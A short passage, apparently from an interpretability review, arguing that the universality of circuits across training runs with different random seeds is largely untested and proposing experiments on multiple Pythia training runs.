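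**Universality** is certain for copies of a released model, because their weights are identical and a finding about one copy holds for all of them. It is largely untested in other cases. A finding might not hold for a model with the same design and training data that started from different random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 autoencoders can't settle whether it does, because all of them describe the same GPT-2. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared five Pythia models, but those differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

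The missing experiment is to look for the same mechanism in several training runs of the same model. Until researchers do this, a circuit found in one trained model is a finding about that model only. If the mechanism appears in all ten networks tested, the share of such networks that have it could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers can already try this on the fifty training runs of Pythia models that Oskar van der Wal and colleagues reported on in 2025.
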